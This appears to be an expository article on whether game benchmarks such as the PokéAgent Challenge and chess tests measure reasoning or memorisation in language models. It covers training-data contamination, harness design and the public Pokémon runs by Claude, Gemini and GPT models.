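# Game-playing benchmarks as out-of-distribution tests of reasoning in language models

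## What does it mean for a game to lie outside a model's training data?

A game-playing benchmark scores how well an AI system plays a game. Researchers now run these benchmarks on large language models, using games that range from chess to the Pokémon video games. Often they want to know whether the models can reason. The argument for using games is that a model can pass a written exam by recalling answers it met during training, while a game keeps producing situations that nobody has written down. This assumes that those situations are absent from the training data, or at least rare enough that recall is little help.

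### How developers train a language model

Training comes in stages, and the first, pretraining, uses by far the most text. A program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds them to the model. After each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to slightly raise the probability of the token that did come next. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns a great deal of grammar and factual knowledge, since both improve its predictions. It keeps no copy of the text, so whatever it retains is stored in the parameters.

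Later stages of training teach the model to follow instructions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the datasets used in these stages for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. One dataset holds example answers to imitate, and another holds pairs of answers, one better than the other. A third holds tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. The reward can come from people, such as the reviewers described in Anthropic's *Model training notice*, who judge several responses to one prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. It can also come from a program that checks whether the model got a sum right or won a game.

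The training distribution is the range of material from all these stages, together with how often each kind of material occurs in it.

For most leading models, outsiders know this distribution only in outline. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Where developers are supposed to list the most relevant domain names, OpenAI gives categories, such as "community and general-interest sites", so readers can't tell whether a particular Pokémon forum or chess database was included. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, assessed 39 such summaries when enforcement began in August 2026, and reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public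 summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no provider had named the websites it crawls.

Companies have reasons not to disclose their training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points to trade secrets and to copyright lawsuits, which make every named source a possible liability. xAI challenged California's disclosure law in court on trade-secret grounds, lost in March 2026 and is appealing. For anyone reading a benchmark score, the most awkward omission is how far the training data overlaps with the tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on their openness and found that none adequately disclosed this overlap for the tests it used to evaluate its models.

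### Why "different from the training data" says little by itself

A model memorises when it stores particular training material in a form it can reproduce or reuse. Cached knowledge is information that a model stored during training and can retrieve instead of working it out, such as the usual reply to a chess opening. A model generalises when it succeeds on cases that its training data did not contain. Contamination occurs when the training data contains test items, their solutions or close equivalents, so that memorisation can be mistaken for generalisation. Spiesberger and colleagues call it soft contamination when the material means the same as a test item but is worded differently.

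Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, give a formal version. Let *p*<sub>train</sub>(*x*) be the probability of meeting a case *x* in the training data, and *p*<sub>test</sub>(*x*) the probability of meeting it in the test. Memorisation is then the ability to answer accurately when the cases come from *p*<sub>train</sub>. Generalisation is the ability to answer accurately when they come from a *p*<sub>test</sub> such that

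*p*<sub>test</sub> ≠ *p*<sub>train</sub>.

These definitions classify test conditions and do not directly describe what happens inside the model. If a model worked out a famous chess position from scratch, its success would still count as memorisation because the position is familiar. Pleiss and colleagues also assume that success on familiar cases comes mostly from recall, which is plausible but does not follow from the formula.

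The inequality is also very easy to satisfy. Suppose a tester picks a hundred questions that appeared word for word in the training data and asks the model only those. Each question has a probability of one in a hundred in the test but a far smaller probability in the training data, which contains so much other text. The two distributions therefore differ, even though every question was in the training data.

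A stricter tester might require that the exact cases be missing from the training data, which is also easy to arrange in games. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby et al., 2026), which introduces a benchmark of the same name, estimates that a Pokémon battle has about 10<sup>564</sup> possible states, so almost any battle will soon reach one that has never occurred before. But choosing a sensible move in that state may still require only one line of a chart that the model has seen thousands of times.

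A test is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its cases differ from the training distribution in a stated respect. For instance, the positions may be of an unusual kind, the rules may have changed, or the model may receive the game as a picture when its training data had only text. The claim "Pokémon is out-of-distribution" is therefore incomplete unless it also states how the game differs from the training data.

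A claim such as "the training data contain no games under these rules" is hard to check because the tester has usually never seen the data. Pleiss and colleagues concede that without the training corpus, crediting a score to generalisation is speculative. They instead estimate familiarity, meaning how much relevant material about a game or position a model is likely to have seen. They treat a chess position as familiar if it occurs at least 1,000 times in a public database of master games, reasoning that such common positions have probably reached the training data too. Dates offer another partial check. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date of collection for GPT-6 Astra's data, so a game that first appeared after that day is new in at least one respect. If the game is a sequel, though, much of what people wrote about its predecessors will still apply.

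### Four kinds of exposure to a game

A model's training data can include at least four kinds of material about a game, and they prepare the model for different things.

Plain facts are the most common kind of game knowledge in training data. Consider a Pokémon battle in which one player has Blastoise, a Water type, and the other has Charizard, a Fire and Flying type. Water moves do double damage to Fire types. Any fan site will have this fact, and Karten and colleagues assume that pretraining text contains move types, damage formulas and the community's rankings of creatures. A model that has stored the fact can answer a quiz question about it and can also pick the right attack if Charizard stays in the battle. But both players choose their actions at the same time, and the opponent may be about to swap Charizard for a Grass type, which takes half damage from Water moves.

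Written walkthroughs also contain plans. A guide to Rock Tunnel, a dark cave in the first Pokémon games, will advise the player to bring a creature that knows Flash, a move that lights up the cave, and will then list the ladders in the right order. A model that has memorised the guide has the whole route in words. But when it plays, it may receive a picture of the screen and have to work out where it is in the cave and which buttons to press. Guides tend to leave that part out because human readers can see for themselves.

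Records of actual play are another possible source of training data. Pokémon Showdown is a free simulator on which people battle one another online, and its public archive of battles goes back more than a decade. Each record contains the players' decisions, turn by turn, and their outcomes. A system that trains on enough of them can learn what good players do with a Blastoise facing a Charizard, including how often the Charizard's owner swaps it out, without reading an explanation. However, the site logs only what a spectator sees, which leaves out what each player knew about their own team. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) introduced a method for reconstructing a player's view from these logs. Karten and colleagues have since released more than four million battle records with the private information inferred. Chatbot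 makers' summaries of their training data leave out details such as whether they train on the raw logs, on such reconstructions or on neither.

Finally, a developer can train the model directly on play by letting it fight battles and giving it a reward of, say, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This works even if nobody has written about the game, and the model may find tactics that no guide mentions. Karten and colleagues trained specialised Pokémon programs partly on battles that such programs had played against each other. They also hold that developers do not explicitly train language models for competitive play. That may well be right, but it is hard to check from outside. OpenAI's summary, for example, mentions synthetic data for "targeted training objectives" but lists no individual tasks.

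A game can be familiar in one of these ways and new in another. If a model's training data includes every Pokémon fan site but no battle logs, the subject is familiar to it but playing the game is new. A specialised program trained only through rewards may beat most humans yet be unable to describe the type chart, because it has never processed language. Some kinds of game knowledge also go out of date faster than others. Players keep inventing strategies, and organisers of competitive play keep revising which creatures each division allows, so a battle log from several years ago may be a poor guide to this year's opponents even if the damage formula has not changed.

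### New to the system, or new to its developers?

So far "new" has meant new to the model. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this standard is too lenient, because developers who know what is coming can build the answer in. He distinguishes system-centric generalisation, in which a system copes with situations it has not itself encountered, from developer-aware generalisation, in which it copes with situations that neither it nor its developers have encountered. Suppose a model that has never read about Rock Tunnel gets through it using a route-finding tool that a programmer put into the harness (the software that connects the model to the game). This is system-centric but not developer-aware generalisation, because the cave is new to the model but the programmer has already seen many caves.

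Conversely, web-scale training data can include material that a system's developers do not realise is there. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The overlap came to light only because the data were public. The Olmo team had reported the model's score on ZebraLogic and later corrected the error.

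Chollet argues more broadly that skill at a task does not by itself measure intelligence, because prior knowledge and training data can produce skill. A table that lists the best move for every position in a game would play perfectly but be useless for anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. If two models win equally many Pokémon battles, one after training on millions of battle logs and the other after reading the rules, the second is more intelligent by this definition, but their win rates would not reveal the difference. Applying the definition requires knowing how much experience a model has had, and the training data of most commercial models is undisclosed.

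Skill that a model gains by training heavily on a game is still skill, and it is enough for somebody who just wants a strong opponent. But it doesn't by itself show that the model will manage some other task it hasn't been trained on.

### Recall and reasoning in the same move

In practice a single move usually draws on both, so the sensible question about a game score is what share each contributed. The Blastoise example can be made exact. Say its player is choosing between Surf, a Water move, and Ice Beam, an Ice move of equal base strength, and suspects that the opponent will swap Charizard for Venusaur, a Grass and Poison type. A move gets a bonus of one half when it shares its user's type, as Surf does here. Under the type chart in force since the second generation of games, Surf then does 3 units of damage to Charizard and 0.75 to Venusaur, while Ice Beam does 1 and 2. (This treats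 the two targets as equally sturdy.) If *q* is the probability of the swap, Surf does more damage on average when

3(1 − *q*) + 0.75*q* > (1 − *q*) + 2*q*,

that is, when *q* is below 8/13, or about 0.62. The multipliers are cached knowledge for any model that has stored the type chart. The comparison is reasoning, if the model carries it out. As for *q*, a model might infer it from how this opponent has played so far, or might simply have absorbed from battle logs what people tend to do in this spot. And a model that has seen enough logs could skip the sum altogether and pick the usual move.

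Pleiss and colleagues allow for such mixtures with a category of chess positions they call near-distribution. They play ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position and discard any resulting position that appears in a database of master games. The remaining positions still have much of the material and pawn structure of ordinary chess, so a model can partly handle them by adapting what it remembers about similar boards.

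Spiesberger and colleagues describe a similar middle ground outside games, which they call shallow generalisation. They trained Olmo 3 on exact and reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning problems. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by about as much on the half the model had not seen. Recall of particular answers cannot explain the gain on the unseen half. But a general improvement in reasoning should also have raised the model's score on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, and that score stayed flat. This is weak evidence against a general improvement, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles, which may have been too hard to show one.

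## Why is Pokémon said to test reasoning rather than recall?

The fullest argument that Pokémon tests reasoning comes from Karten and colleagues, who ran the PokéAgent Challenge as a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, from July to December 2025. More than 100 teams took part, and the organisers have since turned it into a permanent benchmark. Their competition abstract, *The PokéAgent Challenge*, starts from the premise that the best AI models do well at mathematics and code but underperform at out-of-distribution generalisation and at adapting to strategic opponents. The competition had a Battling Track, in which programs fight one another in two-player battles, and a Speedrunning Track, in which they play the opening of Pokémon Emerald, a 2004 role-playing game, as fast as they can.

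### One turn of a battle

The battles run on a modified copy of the Pokémon Showdown simulator. Each player brings six creatures but has only one in play at a time, and loses when all six run out of health. On each turn, both players choose at the same time whether to use one of the active creature's four moves or swap it for a teammate. This gives each player about nine options per turn, and a battle lasts roughly 20 to 100 turns. Some details of the opponent's team, such as its moves and items, stay hidden until they show up in play.

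Blastoise's Surf does 3 units of damage to Charizard and 0.75 to Venusaur, while its Ice Beam does 1 and 2, respectively. Surf is the obvious attack on Charizard, but if the player always chooses it, an opponent who notices can swap to Venusaur and take only 0.75. If only damage matters and the player picks Surf with probability *p*, the average damage is 3*p* + (1 − *p*) if Charizard stays and 0.75*p* + 2(1 − *p*) if it leaves. These are equal when *p* = 4/13, which gives an average of 21/13, or about 1.6 units, whatever the opponent does. Always using Surf guarantees only 0.75, and always using Ice Beam only 1. So there is no single best move to memorise, and a good player has to stay unpredictable or spot a pattern in the opponent's play.

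Real turns are more complicated because attacks can miss and damage varies at random. Under the rules of the latest games, each player may also change one creature's type once per battle. If Charizard became a pure Grass type, Surf's damage would fall from 3 to 0.75 and Ice Beam's would rise from 1 to 2. Players also deduce what they can't see. FoulPlay, the program that won the competition under these rules, narrows down a creature's hidden stats from the damage in each exchange, its speed from which creature moved first, and sometimes its item from how long the weather lasts.

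### Why the organisers call it out-of-distribution

Karten and colleagues call the benchmark out-of-distribution even though models know plenty of Pokémon facts. They argue partly from the gap in score between large and small models, and give three other reasons. First, applying stored facts over many turns, with part of the situation hidden, is fundamentally different from the recognition and retrieval tasks in which contamination usually inflates scores. Second, competitive play is not an explicit goal of language-model training. Third, the metagame, the current state of play among competitive players, keeps shifting, so a model has to adapt.

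The point about retrieval has some merit, since a model that has memorised the type chart still has to win the battle. But the skills someone needs to work out a game from scratch may differ from those a model uses to play it. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe Game Arena, a set of ten games on which Google DeepMind and Kaggle test language models, partly because fixed test sets leak into training data. They asked 15 AI researchers to rate how much each game calls for skills such as planning and reasoning about uncertainty. These ratings describe the games but don't show how a model finds its moves. Two of the ten, checkers and Four in a Row, have known solutions, so a player who had stored the solution could play perfectly without planning.

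Nobody has solved Pokémon, but a lot of good play consists of standard responses to common situations, and some earlier work by the same lead author relied on models knowing them. *PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025) combined a language model with minimax search, which looks ahead through the possible moves and picks the one with the best worst case. Because searching every branch would take far too long, the model proposed a few sensible moves, guessed the opponent's replies and judged the resulting positions. Karten, Nguyen and Jin expected the model to be useful for this because its training data included Pokémon material, which would keep the search close to human play. The benchmark's own language-model players use an extended version of this system.

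Models' choice of team also looks like recall, at least in part. In *A Multi-Agent Pokemon Tournament for Evaluating Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Yashwanth and C, 2025), eight models picked teams from a shared pool. Most chose Swampert and five chose Metagross, both long-standing favourites with human players. The winner, OpenAI's o4-mini, chose legendary creatures with very high stats that most of the other models had passed over. But the prompt included the stats, so the models might have worked out the popular choices for themselves, and seven knockout matches are weak evidence of which approach is better.

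Some of the difficulty language models have with Pokémon is probably imperfect recall or bad arithmetic. If models already had all the facts and only struggled to use them, supplying the facts should make no difference. *Porimon* (Zhuo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a program using GPT-5.6 Luna with its reasoning effort set to none. One version looked up creatures' abilities and items and used a calculator for exact damage ranges, and the other did not. The version with the extra information won significantly more often in a direct comparison over 500 battles, but its advantage in the main tournament was not statistically significant. Because the facts and damage figures were supplied together, the results don't separate the effect of better recall from that of better arithmetic.

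A model can learn a lot about a game even if its developers never set out to teach it. The claim that developers don't train for competitive play may also be becoming outdated. By early 2026, models from Google and OpenAI had finished several Pokémon games. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how Gemini completed Blue, Yellow Legacy and Crystal with a harness that people kept refining. Public successes like these give companies a reason to train for the games. The data is also easy to get. There are records of human play, and the PokéAgent organisers have released 18 million battles between programs.

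### What the competition results show

In the Battling Track, all the top entries used reinforcement learning or search, and none relied on a language model to choose its moves. FoulPlay won one final by 50 battles to 14. PA-Agent, which learned from recorded battles, won the other by 50 to 28, under the rules of the first Pokémon games. Karten and colleagues conclude that Pokémon requires precise computation, such as estimating probabilities and modelling the opponent, which current language models do not do reliably from prompts alone.

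FoulPlay is decent evidence that Pokémon tests reasoning, since it searches ten or more turns ahead along promising lines. But 13 of the 16 places in the final brackets went to teams that built on the organisers' programs, which were trained on millions of battles. Their success shows that practice at Pokémon helps, but it doesn't establish whether language models lose because they reason badly or because they have had too little practice.

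The language models were also short of time. Some switched to cruder methods when the clock ran low, and others ran out of time and lost. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with almost unlimited time. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on it, and the organisers' cost records show that it produced an average of 54 tokens per turn, about two sentences. GPT-5.2 came second with about 4,270. Gemini's harness helped it, and it may have done further reasoning that the count leaves out. If the count is complete, though, the best language model on this supposed test of reasoning wrote out very little reasoning.

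The Speedrunning Track ends when the player beats Roxanne, the first of the game's gym leaders, and the organisers divide the route into 15 milestones. A program receives an image of the screen and some text about its Pokémon's health and levels, but it must work out where the obstacles are. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six finished the route.

| Player | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | Practised speedrunning | 18 minutes |
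| Heatz (first place) | Neural network trained on scripts that a language model wrote | 40:13 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners (second) | Reinforcement learning | 1:14:43 |
| Average human | Ordinary play | 1:22:05 |
| Anthonys (third) | Language model with a harness | 1:29:17 |
| Deepest (fifth) | Language model with a harness | 2:04:29 |

Heatz used its language model before the run to split the route into subgoals and write a small program for each. A neural network then learned to imitate those programs and got faster through reinforcement learning, by finding shorter routes and skipping unnecessary fights. The language model could have drawn its plan partly from memory.

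Clock time is a poor measure of reasoning here because the game keeps running while a model thinks. Deepest needed 649 actions and the winner, Heatz, needed 1,608, so ranking by actions would have put Deepest ahead. Deepest's designers had also given it a guidebook specifying where to go and which starting creature to choose, so it did not have to work those out.

Models may also fail because they read the screen poorly. Karten and colleagues report that people who follow these runs name vision as the main problem, and quote one as saying that Claude "barely knows what up and down are". This complicates the organisers' explanation that models score close to zero without a harness because playing Emerald is out-of-distribution for them. Reading the screen and pressing the buttons may be out-of-distribution even if the plot and the rules are not.

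A system can apparently learn some of what general-purpose models lack by watching people play. *ASH*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a system that, whenever it gets stuck in Emerald, finds relevant internet videos and learns from them. The system kept making progress for hours, while a general-purpose model stalled within minutes. A program that only imitated recorded play also stalled, so the footage was not enough without a way to choose and use it.

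Newer models are better at the opening of a similar game. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 could all reach the first badge of Pokémon Blue with a general-purpose harness. Opus 5, the fastest, took about four times as many game frames as the human record.

### Does the number of possible battles matter?

Many descriptions of Pokémon as a test of generalisation emphasise the number of possible teams and battle states. *VGC-Bench* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for the official tournament format, attributes the game's value to its vast number of possible teams and variety of strategies. Karten and colleagues calculate their figure of 10<sup>564</sup> battle states by counting about 10<sup>215</sup> possible teams, which gives 10<sup>430</sup> pairs of teams, and multiplying the number of pairs by the possible combinations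 of health, status effects and field conditions.

Much of this variety hardly affects play. Fine adjustments to the creatures' stats multiply the number of teams by about 10<sup>113</sup>, and a creature with 200 health points left counts as a different state from one with 201. The organisers also made a narrower count that left out creatures found on fewer than 1% of teams, and any move, item or other setting that fewer than 1% of a creature's users choose. This left 117 species and about 10<sup>38</sup> teams. If both players choose from these teams and the rest of the calculation stays the same, the number of battle states falls to about 10<sup>210</sup>.

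That is still far too many states for any training set to cover, but so is the number in chess, about 10<sup>47</sup> by the organisers' figures. A model doesn't need to have seen every state if similar states usually call for similar moves. Popular creatures appear in many battles, so the archives probably cover the common kinds of state well.

### Battle scores and other benchmarks

Karten and colleagues also compared battling with ordinary tests of language models. They used a collection of public scores called BenchPress, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) describe in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. The main finding from that collection is that two numbers per model predict most of its scores. Roughly, the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

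*s*<sub>*mb*</sub> ≈ *c*<sub>*b*</sub> + *x*<sub>*m*</sub>*u*<sub>*b*</sub> + *y*<sub>*m*</sub>*v*<sub>*b*</sub>.

Here *c*<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's average score, *x*<sub>*m*</sub> and *y*<sub>*m*</sub> are the model's two numbers, and *u*<sub>*b*</sub> and *v*<sub>*b*</sub> are the benchmark's weights for them. The first number tracks general capability. The second separates types of task, with coding towards one end and competition mathematics towards the other.

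The PokéAgent organisers' version covered 83 models and 49 benchmarks, and the two factors explained 91% of the variance in scores. For the 16 models they had also tested in battles, the organisers added GXE, a model's estimated percentage chance of beating a random opponent from a given pool. The same two factors explained only 27% of the variance in GXE. The organisers conclude that battling is almost unrelated to standard benchmarks.

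That overstates how different battling is from the other benchmarks. GXE's correlations with them averaged 0.45 in absolute value and reached 0.77 for the closest one. With 16 models, unrelated scores would average about 0.2 by chance, so battling does seem to have something in common with the rest. Comparing 91% with 27% is also unfair, because the factors came from the 49 benchmarks and should fit those better than a new one. A fairer comparison would leave out one ordinary benchmark at a time and see how well the other 48 explain it.

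Some of the mismatch may be noise. Dividing each model's total cost by its cost per battle suggests that GPT-5.2 played about 130 battles on the long-timer leaderboard, Kimi K2.5 about 18 and MiniMax M2.5 only 11. If the comparison used ratings from that leaderboard, some of them were very rough. The models' settings also varied a lot. Grok-3, for instance, averaged nine output tokens per turn, too few for written reasoning, while BenchPress scores often come from whichever setting a developer chose to advertise.

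Even if measured perfectly, a lack of correlation would not show that Pokémon is unfamiliar to the models. A Pokémon trivia quiz would test only recall, yet it might also correlate poorly with mathematics benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention research that links their second factor to how much a model trained on the kind of task being tested. Differences in training could affect Pokémon scores in the same way. If one company trained on Showdown logs and another didn't, their models' battle results would differ by more than general ability predicts.

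### Can a shifting metagame keep the test new?

The changing metagame is the most promising of the organisers' reasons because rule changes have known dates, which testers could compare with the end of each model's training data. Suppose a rule change in March makes several popular teams illegal. A tester could have models whose training data end before March, and others whose data end well after it, play under both the old and new rules. If performance under the new rules drops more for the models with older data, recent material was probably helping the others. If both groups hold up equally well, the older models have handled a change that their training data could not have covered.

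Karten and colleagues do not split their results by training cut-off, and their benchmark's design reduces the effect of any shift in the metagame. Programs play one another on a separate server, so a new idea among human players matters only if it reaches the programs' teams or training. The harness also gives language models statistics on which moves and abilities human players use for each creature, so a model with old training data can catch up if those statistics are recent. One of the two main rulesets uses only the 151 creatures from the original games. The metagame argument does not apply to the Speedrunning Track, since Emerald stays the same and people have been writing walkthroughs of it for two decades.

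Fujinuma and colleagues varied familiarity by changing the game. They compared Pokémon Blue with Tuxemon, an open-source game of the same type that they expect to be much rarer in training data. They gave ten models a recording of the button presses that reach the first gym in each game, and 200 rounds to edit it into a faster one. The models' rankings on the two games had a correlation of −0.18, and the researchers infer that results on a popular game do not predict results on an unfamiliar one.

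Ten models are too few to distinguish a correlation of −0.18 from a moderate positive one. The Pokémon ranking also contains little information, because no model shortened that recording by more than 1%. The games differ more clearly in how many models reached the gym. Every model found at least one faster route to the Pokémon gym, while four of the ten never submitted a recording that reached the Tuxemon gym. This may be because the models are familiar with Pokémon, or because a changed button press is less likely to ruin a run in that game.

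## How much of a game score comes from the model?

A language model takes in text and pictures and produces text, so it needs a harness to turn the game into input and its output into moves. Some harnesses do little more than pass on screenshots, while others add maps, route plans and helper programs. Every score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a difference between two models' scores can easily come from how their harnesses were written.

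### One move, step by step

Suppose the player is in Viridian City, the second town of Pokémon Red, and needs to enter the Pokémon Center, where creatures recover their health. With a fairly typical harness from 2025, the move goes roughly like this:

1. The harness pauses the emulator, the program that imitates the Game Boy, and takes a screenshot.
2. It reads some values from the game's memory, such as the name of the town, the player's coordinates and which tiles the player can walk on.
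3. It writes these values out as text. It may also draw on the screenshot, with red squares over walls and cyan squares over open ground.
4. It adds the model's notes and a summary of earlier turns, because the model retains nothing from one call to the next.
5. The model writes some reasoning and outputs an action, which may be a few buttons ("up, up, A") or just the coordinates of the door.
6. If the model gave coordinates, a path-finding program works out the route and converts it into button presses.
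7. The harness presses the buttons, waits for the screen to settle and starts again.

Some harnesses also call a second copy of the model from time to time to criticise the first one's play.

Most of these aids compensate for something models did badly. In *Research Notes* (2025), an anonymous writer describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Red with nearly the same harness. Without the coloured squares, the models kept trying to walk through walls. They also invented a location when the town's name wasn't given in text, and carried on as if it were right. Even when given the name, they sometimes concluded it was a mistake, until the writer added a stern instruction to trust it.

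Karten and colleagues describe such systems by five components. State is the information about the game that reaches the model, including the red squares. Tools are the actions and helper programs available to it, such as the path-finder. Memory is whatever carries over between turns, feedback is how the system checks the results of its actions, and fine-tuning is any further training of the model for the task. The builders of the best-known public harnesses did not fine-tune the models, though the models' developers may have trained them on Pokémon beforehand.

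### What the public runs had to work with

Karten and colleagues list what the harnesses of the main 2025 runs supplied. The table adds two runs from 2026, based on descriptions from Anthropic and from *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

| Run | Result | Supplied besides plain screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red (2025) | Three of eight badges at launch | Location, walkable tiles, team's stats, path-finder, knowledge base |
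| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue (May 2025) | Finished in about 406 hours | Positions of objects, properties of tiles, path-finding agent, map markers, notepad |
| GPT-5, Red (August 2025) | Finished in 6,470 steps | Location, team's stats, money, tile colours, goal tracker, notepad |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Red (May 2026) | Finished | Marked walkable tiles, zoom tool, saved screenshots, notes |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed (June 2026) | Finished | No maps, navigation aids or extra game information |

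Claude 3.7's three badges were a big improvement on Claude 3.5, which Futurism reported had stalled in the first town. According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, David Hershey of Anthropic built the harness to read the game's memory because Claude tended to misread the screen. Claude later got lost in a cave called Mt. Moon and dug its way back to the start more than 100 times.

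Gemini soon overtook Claude. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, put Gemini at about 68,000 actions and Claude at about 215,000, but noted that Gemini's harness gave it more detailed labels and a text map. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, adds that the prompt included a few gameplay tips and an instruction to explore, and that a second instance of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns. Another helper solved the boulder puzzles near the end of the game. According to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue*, this helper and the path-finder were also instances of Gemini, so the model solved the puzzles, but the developer had identified boulder puzzles as a separate problem and written instructions for them.

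The same developer kept changing the harness during the first run. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), his Q&A page about the project, he says he was improving Gemini's general reasoning and gave only one specific hint, that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. He made no changes during the second run.

TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* compared GPT-5's 6,470 steps with 18,184 for o3. Comparisons with Claude or Gemini are much less informative because the projects count different things as a step. Claude's unit also changed between runs, when Hershey let Opus 4.7 queue more button presses per turn than earlier versions. One commenter on the LessWrong post suspects that Opus 4.7 needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to get equally far, despite its lower step count.

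It is hard to tell how much of Claude's eventual win came from the model and how much from the harness. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles, in about 30,000 steps and then spent months there, failing to push boulders onto switches. Hershey then added the zoom tool and the ability to save screenshots. Opus 4.7 finished the game, but it could see the switches without zooming in, so the post attributes the win mainly to the model's better vision. The new harness was also weaker in some ways, because Hershey had at some point removed the critic, some hints about the graphics and some general advice. Opus 4.7 was also lucky that none of its creatures could learn Dig, a move that earlier versions had used to give up on caves and leave, losing their progress. Nobody seems to have run Opus 4.6 with the new harness, which would have been the obvious check.

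Another commenter disputes that vision was the problem, saying that Opus 4.6 identified the switch as an unusual tile but treated it as decoration. If so, the failure was mostly one of reasoning, because a player looking for somewhere to push a boulder should try the one tile that looks different.

### How much can a model do without help?

Karten and colleagues report that the leading models of 2025 scored close to zero in Emerald without a harness. The models wandered about, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, which have general-purpose harnesses, lost track of their progress over thousands of decisions, even with a path-finding tool. The organisers concluded that any progress required a harness with modules for perception, memory, planning and action.

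Much of this conclusion no longer holds for later models. Gemini finished Blue again in about March 2026 without the ready-made map, the boulder helper or the path-finding agent, though it could still write Python scripts to find its way. Then Fable 5 finished FireRed, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone. Anthropic called the harness "minimal" but did not publish its code, the number of attempts or the number of steps.

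Hu tried to fill this gap in July 2026 with *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Hu had examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found that only one showed the model nothing but screenshots. Some that advertised human-like vision quietly added coordinates from the game's memory. Hu's own harness sends Fable 5 the current screenshot and the model's notes. The model can press buttons or rewrite the notes, and every 20 turns its own summary replaces the history. The game keeps running while the model thinks. Fable 5 won the first badge of a Chinese translation of FireRed after 1,785 turns, and the run to that point cost $65.40. However, its reasoning logs show that it recalled parts of the plot before reaching them.

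FireRed is a different game from Emerald, but *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) repeated the exercise with Sapphire, which has the same region and almost the same opening as Emerald. Hu reports that Fable 5 played faster than it had in FireRed, within the same limit of 2,000 turns. So a strong model no longer needs separate modules to read the screen or plan the route. It probably still needs some memory, because a model that receives only the current screen cannot tell whether it has already delivered a parcel.

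Smaller models are still far behind. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy games, such as unlocking a door or fishing for a Pokémon. The models saw only the screen, and a harness split each task into subgoals and reviewed failures. None completed half of the tasks, and they often struggled to walk up to something and interact with it. Ashok and colleagues attribute the finished public runs to harnesses that read the game's memory, and conclude that even frontier models cannot play through a game like Pokémon without such help. That is a reasonable explanation of the 2025 runs, but Fable 5 had finished FireRed without this help three months before the paper.

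### Knowledge that comes from the programmer

A harness can also contain facts about the game, so a system's prior knowledge may come from the harness as well as from the model's training. In Pokémon Emerald, for example, Mudkip is a good first creature because it is a Water type and Roxanne, the first gym leader, uses Rock types. A system might choose Mudkip because the model learned about Roxanne's team in training or because a programmer put the advice in the prompt, and the finishing time doesn't show which.

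The speedrunning team Deepest, for example, wrote a guidebook that named Mudkip. The team also supplied reference pictures of important buildings that are hard to tell apart. The path-finder used only tiles that the system had already seen, so in one sense the system worked under human-like perceptual constraints, as the team says. That description doesn't cover the information about the game in the guidebook.

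A developer's knowledge of the game can also enter through the choice of tools. The PokéAgent organisers' harness includes a helper for gym puzzles such as the electric barriers in Mauville, and another that compares the player's situation with accurate map data when the system gets stuck. Anthonys, the third-placed entrant, divided the route into seven phases with separate instructions for each. A programmer who knew nothing about Emerald would have had no reason to build these. Even a general tip may come from watching a model fail. *Research Notes* describes telling the models that doors are usually at the bottom of buildings, which saved them from circling a building in search of one.

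Extra information can hurt performance. When Karten and colleagues let their system consult Pokémon wikis, it sometimes did worse, because it found contradictory advice or applied advice meant for a different version of the game. They left wiki access out of their baselines.

Models can fail even at a game they know well. The three models in *Research Notes* all knew that Professor Oak appears in the grass north of the first town in Red, but they mistook his assistant for him and took hundreds of actions trying to trigger the scene. In the opening room, they also walked confidently to a bed or a plant that they had mistaken for the stairs. The near-zero result in Emerald is therefore weak evidence that the game was unfamiliar.

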